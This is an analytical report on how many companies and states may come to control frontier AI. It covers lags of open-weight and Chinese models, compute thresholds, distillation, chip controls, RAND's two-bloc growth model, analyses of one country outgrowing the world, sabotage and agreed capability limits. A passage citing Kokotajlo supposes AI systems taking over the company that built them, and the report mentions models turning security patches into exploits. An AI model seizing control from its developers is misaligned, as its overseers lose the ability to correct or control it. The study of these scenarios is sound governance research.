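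Followers can catch up if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvement hardly matters and almost anyone can now have one as good as the best. The AI needed to enforce a constitution might reach a similar ceiling. Finnveden and colleagues thought that human-level AI would be enough, and if so, all 29 developers in the example could eventually have it. But in a direct contest, such as a cyberattack on a defended network, a small advantage might decide the outcome however capable both sides were.

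In Epoch AI's data, one follower nearly matched a leader's model with much less compute, but the leader had improved by then. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after using an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train it. In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which was trained with about 11 times less compute and came within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By then OpenAI's best model scored about four points higher than GPT-5. The estimate of GPT-5's training compute is speculative, and distillation may partly explain why Moonshot needed less.

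### How many models pass a compute threshold

Kumar and Manning made forecasts for several thresholds besides 10^26 operations. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that 40 per cent of it, falling to 30 per cent in 2027, would go into training models for release. They divided this training compute among larger and smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models, with 90 per cent ranges.

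| Training operations | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| More than 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| More than 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecasts for 2025 look about right so far. A list by Epoch AI, whose newest entries date from the middle of 2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and another 22 that may be. Epoch AI estimates that three models were above 10^26 by July 2025 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4), which already matched the bottom of the forecast range for the end of the year. The 2026 forecasts are much harder to check because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for most of the leading closed models released this year.

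There are far fewer developers than models. Twelve developers trained the 33 models on the list, and two of them trained the three models above 10^26. Epoch AI has separately projected more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030, but just a few dozen developers could produce that many if each released several.

Training compute thresholds are also becoming a poor guide to who has capable AI. A regulator that counted only models above 10^26 FLOP would have missed both GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, and Kimi K2.5. GPT-5's training compute is estimated at below 10^26 FLOP, and Kimi K2.5's at below 10^25.

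### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one between January and May 2026. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

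The average gap in scores was eight points, or almost seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. This suggests that the four-month figure understates how far behind the followers are.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 by much more on a private software engineering test, which developers could not have seen, than on a public one. GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on the public test and GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent, while on the private test they scored 42 and 78 per cent.

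Other comparisons show the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more closely to the public tests.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at carrying out cyberattacks in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months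 behind in cyber ability in October.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, overall | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
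| AISI, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyberattacks | 6–7 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 led some people to think that China had almost caught up with the United States. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released K3, which rivalled the best American models on important tests (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought the model could reduce the American lead to weeks.

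Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a normal step forward for Chinese AI that happened to be very strong in a few visible areas. It took first place in a ranking of models that build web pages, ahead of Claude Fable 5. But it solved only about 39 per cent of the problems in the hardest part of a research-level mathematics test, where some American models solved close to 90 per cent (The Decoder, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*). In a joint American and British test of cyberattack ability, it scored 32.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, according to Mowshowitz in *On Kimi K3*.

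It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models caught up about twice as fast in each era as in the one before. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of AI agents. But these figures measure the time taken to match the first model of an era. OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing a new model every 51 days on average, so they had probably released about three more by the time an open model matched Opus 4.5.

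Together, the estimates suggest a lag of roughly four to ten months, with no clear trend. They all measure how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level. The followers might need much longer to reach the leaders' current level, particularly after a sudden advance. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

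If open-weight models continued to trail the leading models by as much as they have recently, anyone with enough chips could run AI capable of enforcing a constitution less than a year after the first developer had it. If takeoff lasted several years, many governments and companies would then have this ability before the leader was far beyond it. But if it took only a few months, the leader would have completed it before the first open-weight copy appeared.

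### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Parker Whitfill, who has studied whether scarce compute would limit an intelligence explosion, argues that AI that does AI research might help a rival overtake the leader. Many people expect it to protect the leader's position instead. But suppose the leader spends $10 billion on each of three generations of models, and each generation helps to design the next. If the leader then sells access to the third, a rival can use it to design the fourth without having paid the $30 billion. The rival could reach the fourth generation first, after spending far less.

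Here the follower uses the leader's model to do research and tries to build a better one, whereas distillation trains a model to imitate its teacher.

One reply is that the leader can keep its best model to itself. It could instead sell weaker general models, strong models that do only narrow tasks, or finished products that its AI has made. It could also limit how much computing each customer can use, since AI research would need an enormous amount.

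How far a follower trails the leader depends on how long the leader waits before releasing each model. Suppose each generation takes six months to build and the leader starts on the next one immediately. If the leader releases each model four months after finishing it, a follower that uses that model and works at the same speed always finishes the next generation four months behind. If the leader waits a year, the follower is a year behind, or two generations. Using the leader's models therefore lets a follower keep the gap constant, but the follower can overtake only if it works faster or the leader gets stuck.

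In 2026, leaders delayed their releases but still sold very strong models. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days between finishing its training and releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, it released Fable 5 about 114 days later. A follower four to six months behind the public frontier that released its own models immediately would then have been about eight to ten months behind Anthropic's private frontier.

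Followers also cannot count on access to the leaders' models. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). A follower whose research relied on them would have had to find a replacement immediately.

So far, followers with much less compute have stayed close to the leaders without overtaking them. Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference, because it reduces the compute needed only several-fold and the leaders can also copy good ideas from the followers. This record is weak evidence against Whitfill's argument, since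 people still did much of the research in 2026. A better-funded follower might also do more with the same access.

Keeping the best model private is expensive, because the leader needs customers to pay its computing bills. But chips that serve customers cannot run research at the same time. If AI research became valuable enough, a leader would do better to keep its best model and most of its chips for its own use, provided that investors kept funding it. Whitfill's argument is therefore weakest when AI research is most powerful, unless someone steals the private model.

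### Deliberate limits on copying

Leading developers try to stop customers from distilling their models, but distillation is hard to detect. A follower that spread 4 billion tokens over 10,000 accounts would need only 400,000 from each, about as much text as a few long books. The investment firm Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive for Chinese companies, but not to end it if governments support it.

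American restrictions on chip exports make it harder for Chinese developers to run experiments, train large models and serve customers, but do not stop them from learning a method or downloading a model. Chinese developers have avoided the restrictions partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

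Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If each new model is four months behind the frontier at release, then with a release every six months, the lag grows to ten months before the next model arrives and averages seven. With a release every twelve months, it grows to sixteen and averages ten. The real effect could be larger, because a developer with less compute would probably also be further behind at release.

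The rule's effect will depend on how strictly officials grant licences, how many chips smugglers can supply, and how quickly China improves its own chips. In April, before the rule, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but was much less certain about the longer run. Open weights also weaken the controls. If companies outside China run Kimi K3 on their own computers, Moonshot can win users without having the chips to serve them.

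Limits on chips and distillation affect who can build the next model but do little about models that are already public, which can be dangerous even when they are well behind the frontier. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### The forecasts of nuclear spread

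Nuclear weapons, an earlier dangerous technology, have spread to fewer countries than President John F. Kennedy feared. In March 1963, when four countries had them, he said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A tenth country, South Africa, built a few bombs and then dismantled them.

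A simple extrapolation of the number of nuclear powers would also have been too high. After the United States built the first bomb in 1945, four more countries tested one by 1964, or one every 4.75 years. At that pace there would be 18 today.

The forecasts failed mainly because many countries that could have built a bomb never did. Some relied on an ally's protection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up the weapons and accepted inspections. Governments could also watch for the large plants that produce bomb material, and threaten or bribe countries that tried to build them. The access effect likewise describes how many developers *could* build a given model, and far fewer may actually build it.

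AI developers have much stronger reasons to go ahead than nuclear weapons programs do, because their product earns money from the first day and a bomb earns none. Only a few producers can make advanced chips, as with bomb material, but chips have millions of legitimate customers, so a suspicious purchase is harder to spot. An open-weight release, which has no nuclear equivalent, gives a finished model to people who could never have built one. No treaty stops a developer from publishing its weights, and one signed after the release would come too late, because nobody can recall the copies.

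## Whether countries rather than companies will be the actors that count

Only states have ever owned nuclear weapons, but the most capable AI belongs to companies. Those companies have no armies, and their governments can tax them, regulate them or seize their computers. When permanent outcomes become possible, either a company or its government might be making the decisions.

Paul Christiano, who doubts that a small project could outproduce the world, thinks a large country might pull far ahead. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him as agreeing that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to gain a large enough technological lead to win a war easily. Christiano expects this to take less and less time if progress speeds up, but he doesn't expect corporations to do the same.

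Kokotajlo replies that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the US government, rather than fighting it, through lobbying and activism that technology has made far more effective, perhaps with some dirty tricks. He also usually assumes that AI systems the company built or bought would have taken over the company first, so its managers would not be in charge.

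Both views could be right, since a company that captured a state would use the state's army and industry. Capture looks difficult, because rival companies, generals and foreign governments all want influence over the same officials. But a company that succeeded could turn the state against its competitors, so capture would tend to leave one developer in that country.

A reader of the review suggested that domination requires at most roughly half of the world's output, because an actor with more than that could probably win by ordinary military force, without new weapons or methods of persuasion. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 750-fold from its level in the third quarter of 2026 to equal half of world output. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so it would only have to double its share.

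### How governments could change the count

Suppose there are four frontier developers in the United States and three in China. They count as seven actors if they all act independently, but as two if each government can make its developers hand over their models. The governments could achieve this without merging the companies, by buying from all of them, as they do from arms manufacturers, and keeping the legal power to direct them in an emergency. The US government showed some of that power in June 2026, when it abruptly withdrew two of Anthropic's models.

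Counting by country already gives a much smaller number than counting by company. The five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025 had an effective number of about 4.5, but all five were American. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. Those shares give an effective number of about 1.7 when the European Union is counted as one country.

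States can also keep the number of actors from falling. A government can fund a developer that would otherwise have gone out of business, reserve chips for it, or stop a foreign company from buying it. A state with nuclear weapons but no frontier developer might still be able to refuse an outcome that others want to impose on it.

### RAND's model of two blocs

An economic lead might decide which states still matter, even without a war. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, models a contest between a leading bloc and a following one. The leader gains a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance without a large outside shock.

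The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: how good their technology is, how widely they deploy AI in their economies, and how much hardware they have to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so a technology gap of 1 means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. If investment adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. A leader with technology twice as good, and enough AI to make its workforce three times as effective, would then have six times the follower's income per person.

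Both leads tend to fade as the follower copies the leader. But better technology encourages the leader to deploy more AI, and wider use produces experience that improves the technology. If hardware is plentiful, and once the initial head start is over, the gaps change each year by

technology: β × (deployment gap) − a × (technology gap)

deployment: ρ × (technology gap) − b × (deployment gap)

Here a and b are the rates at which the two leads fade, β is how much deployment improves technology, and ρ is how much better technology increases deployment. When a and b are positive, the lead feeds on itself if

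β × ρ > a × b

Suppose both leads would fade by 20 per cent a year on their own, so that a and b are each 0.2 and a × b is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps eventually grow by about 10 per cent a year, even though the follower is copying the leader the whole time. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

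A shortage of hardware weakens the flywheel, because AI that nobody can run teaches nobody anything. But a richer bloc can buy more hardware, deploy more AI, improve its technology and become richer still. If μ is how strongly an income lead increases the hardware lead, and c is the rate at which the hardware lead fades, this reinvestment loop takes over when

β × μ > a × (c − μ)

When a is 0.15, c is 0.2 and β is 0.5, the follower catches up if μ is 0.03, but a μ of 0.05 is just enough for the leader to pull away. Scarce chips can therefore protect a leader that invests heavily, although they slow its growth.

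A technology lead can also directly produce a larger lead if better AI speeds up AI research, as in a software intelligence explosion. In the model, a is then negative, and the lead grows for every combination of the other values that Sytsma considers.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. The table shows the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

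| Head start and investment | Gap closes over time | Gap widens, but less than 100-fold after 20 years | Income gap of 100-fold or more within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months, fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months, slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months, fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. Many of the widening gaps were small. In the runs where the gap widened but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's after 20 years.

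Technology was self-reinforcing in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Another 80 runs reached it through the hardware loop, and two through the flywheel alone. The explosive runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the others took longer.

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. Under a policy called full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and makes its hardware harder to expand. The strong version prevented a 100-fold gap in 12 per cent of the explosive cases and 93 per cent of the others. Where it failed in the explosive cases, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. Starting earlier raised its success rate in those cases to about 25 per cent. A milder policy of limiting the leader's sales in other countries prevented the gap in fewer than 1 per cent of the explosive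 cases.

### How much the simulations can tell us

The percentages depend on the range of inputs chosen for the model, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the strength of technology's feedback on itself evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in 62.5 per cent of draws. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would therefore have had positive feedback, and 1,942 of them (about 78 per cent) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, 82 (about 5 per cent) did.

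For someone who thinks self-reinforcing technology has a 10 per cent chance, these two rates imply about a 13 per cent chance of a 100-fold gap, rising to about 42 per cent if they think it has a 50 per cent chance. The simulations are therefore much more informative about the effects of self-reinforcing technology than about whether it will happen.

The upper feedback value of 0.50 also has a weak basis. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying. The technology gap then grows by a constant 0.525 a year. But the model's equations multiply the feedback value by the existing gap, so a value of 0.50 produces roughly that growth only when the gap is about 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. A leader that starts 10 per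 cent ahead would initially widen the gap by only about 0.05 a year, while one already far ahead would widen it by much more than 0.525.

Denial's poor performance in the explosive cases is also partly due to the assumption that even the strong version lowers technology's feedback on itself by only 0.06. If the feedback is 0.30, denial reduces it to 0.24, and the lead still grows. A policy that stopped the leader's research for a year could do much better.

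The model has only two actors, which is its largest limitation for estimating how many will matter. It can show one bloc leaving another behind, but not whether five followers would pool their technology or whether an alliance would split. It also measures income per person rather than the size of the economy, and a small country could be 100 times as rich per head as China and still have a smaller economy. Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage does not by itself give the leader the power to coerce anyone. A much poorer bloc with nuclear weapons might still matter.

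### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson examines the same possibility with many countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He starts from the idea that AGI would let countries turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so an economy would grow faster the larger it was. Suppose two closed economies have 60 and 40 per cent of world output and follow the growth curve he uses. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown 2.5-fold and the larger has 86 per cent of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 per cent.

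Real economies trade, so the relevant size is that of a trading bloc. The United States, with 25 per cent of world output, could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would first need more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A 25 per cent share cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

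No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Davidson doesn't think this would rule out a bid for dominance. If output was doubling every year, a country would recover within two years, and it could also reduce trade gradually.

Davidson takes technological copying much more seriously. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers and machines, most of which are outside the United States. An American company might instruct workers in Germany to build advanced robots in existing German factories. People there could then study the robots and use them to build more. The US government could forbid such deals, but American companies would lose revenue and perhaps lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest, but only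 with a large and well-coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks a group that had seized power might make that effort, as might an American-led alliance trying to leave authoritarian countries behind.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objects that leaks will fall sharply once AI does the research. No human employees would know the important secrets, so rivals could not get them by recruiting staff. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then win if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Having AI do the research could stop leaks from the laboratory, but other people could still take apart the robots in the German factory.

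One group could outgrow the rest more than once. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. A bloc of 51 could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. Fear of being in the next group to lose might discourage the first bloc from forming, but it might not discourage a bloc whose members share an ideology or can make binding promises not to split.

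A temporary lead could become permanent if the leading country used it to claim resources in space. Otherwise, Davidson expects the leader to reach the limits of technology eventually and the others to catch up. A country that produced 90 per cent of world output for only a few years, but claimed 90 per cent of the Solar System's energy in that time, would keep its advantage even after other countries matched its technology.

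Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion of machines and had nine months before rivals caught up, their value would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, his estimate for just after AGI, this would take almost nine years. He later judged faster doubling more plausible, because the company might have gone through a software intelligence explosion first.

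A company's one advantage over a country is that it can more easily refuse deals that give away its technology. But to win, it would have to build an industrial economy larger than everyone else's without its government intervening. Davidson calls this unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". Like Christiano, he considers a country or an alliance the more likely winner, though he deliberately leaves war out of his analysis.

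### A single Western project

The governments of the United States and its allies could merge their AI developers into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it very unclear whether this would be good.

The case for a merger is that Western developers would no longer have to race one another and could spend more time on safety. Combining their computers might widen their lead over China, and they could later use some of that lead to slow down. One project would also have fewer security systems to defend, and government security services would probably protect it.

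Much of this depends on how China responds. It might merge its own developers and try harder to steal the Western models. A merged Western project could also become slow and bureaucratic, and pausing it might be politically difficult for a government that had justified it as a way to beat China. Competition also has some safety benefits, because rivals examine one another's systems and try to look more responsible.

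Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. No competitor would have the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and it could keep its best AI for itself. A law could require it to share, but a very powerful project might ignore it. This judgement depends partly on how dangerous AI itself is. Forethought puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and someone who puts it much higher has more reason to want an end to racing between projects.

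A merger would reduce the number of Western developers to one. If China also merged its developers, the seven in the earlier example would become two. Forethought suggests that a central project might only train and test the basic models, while several companies adapt and sell them. There would still be several sellers, but all of them would depend on one developer.

Forethought does not think a merger is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and still cover their costs. Competition law also works against monopolies, and governments can control military uses through contracts.

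To prevent one developer from getting too far ahead, governments could require it to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best. A tenfold difference in effective compute corresponds to about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so at the recent pace of progress the rule would limit a lead to about 13 months. That is longer than any recent lead among the top three developers, so the rule would matter mainly if one of them suddenly pulled away.

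### Multinational development

Countries that cannot compete alone could build frontier AI together. Abecassis and colleagues propose this for "bridge powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China that have substantial AI resources. They fear that these countries will otherwise have to either depend on foreign AI, which its owners could withdraw, or refuse to use it and fall behind. They cite the European consortium behind Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents.

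Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. These researchers may have ties to those countries, but one who was born in France and has spent twenty years in California may not want to return. For computing power, Abecassis and colleagues rely partly on five European "gigafactories" that were due to have more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

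Half a million modern chips would be enough to train a strong model, but probably not enough to keep up with the leading developers. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The proposal projected that the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Both figures are much smaller than the roughly $122 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on research computing by that year. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that keeping up would require much more investment, and hope that new methods and a narrower focus will make up some of the difference.

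If the partnership reached the frontier, it would add one developer but give several governments a say. It might also add another actor who could block a settlement between the United States and China. If it stayed a year behind, its members would gain some independence but still couldn't lock anything in first.

A broader project could include the countries that are already ahead. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether governments should develop AGI together. If every leading power joined, the world might have only one frontier project. Its constitution would matter a great deal, because Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could gradually become a world government after a large enough intelligence explosion. Ten members would count as ten actors if each could veto a decision, but as something closer to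 one if they had given all authority to a director.

### Sabotage of the leader

Proposals for an American race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it could overcome every other state's military. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if other governments believe this too, they have reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. They could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, and might even risk a limited nuclear strike.

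Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, did not know about the project, or expected to win because the race was so close. They think a project of the necessary scale would be unlikely to stay secret. Data centers would be hard to hide, but the decisive advance might be a better algorithm running on computers that everyone already knew about. Developers have kept strong models private for months. A rival that did not know how far ahead the leader was could attack too late or for no reason.

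Successful sabotage of the leader makes a single winner less likely. Suppose the leading country is six months ahead of a second and eight months ahead of a third, and an attack sets it back by nine months. The second country would then lead, with all three within three months of one another. But the leader can sabotage its followers too, which would reduce the number of contenders. An attack on the Taiwanese factories that make nearly everyone's chips would slow the whole field and favour whoever already had the most chips. A wider war could remove several actors at once.

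Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of attack gives states a reason to agree not to build superintelligence. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone is worth 3, both racing is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. Each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 5, racing would always be better, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether trust can solve the problem therefore depends on how bad winning would be for the winner, which might start a war, lose control of the AI or lose its own democracy.

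An agreement needs inspection, and on this point their argument looks weaker than it did in 2024. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the wider economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But the leading projects of 2026 are run by companies with enormous numbers of customers, and the same chips can switch between serving those customers and running research within a day. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were being used for as well as where they were.

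### Agreed limits on capability

In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers themselves agree on limits for AI. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits based on a measure called perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and add safeguards before each further step, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

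Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 10, a model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely ones. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which here is about 2.3. Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would promise not to go beyond a certain level until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its AI.

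In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. It is also easy to manipulate, and limiting it would push developers to do more reinforcement learning instead.

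A limit that worked would probably increase the number of developers at the frontier. Suppose three followers are two, five and seven months behind the leader. If the leader stops at the limit for six months, two of them catch up. If it stops for a year, all three do, and the four developers start the next stage from the same point. But Pachocki's version would let each developer continue when it reached its own milestone. If the leader reached its milestone after three months, only one follower would have caught up, and the leader might then move ahead again.

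A limit on loss alone could also make developers appear equally advanced when they were not. The developer with the most computing power for reinforcement learning could build a much more capable model without exceeding the limit. Developers would need to include other measures to prevent this, and Kaplan thinks a complete system would have to deal with these drawbacks.

An agreement to stop at a limit could most benefit the developers outside it. If all the American companies stopped and a Chinese developer seven months behind did not, it would pass them after seven months, or perhaps later if it depended on copying their models. It could then be the only developer beyond the limit. A long pause would therefore require the American and Chinese governments to bind their own developers and check each other's. Those governments would then control how many developers could go further.
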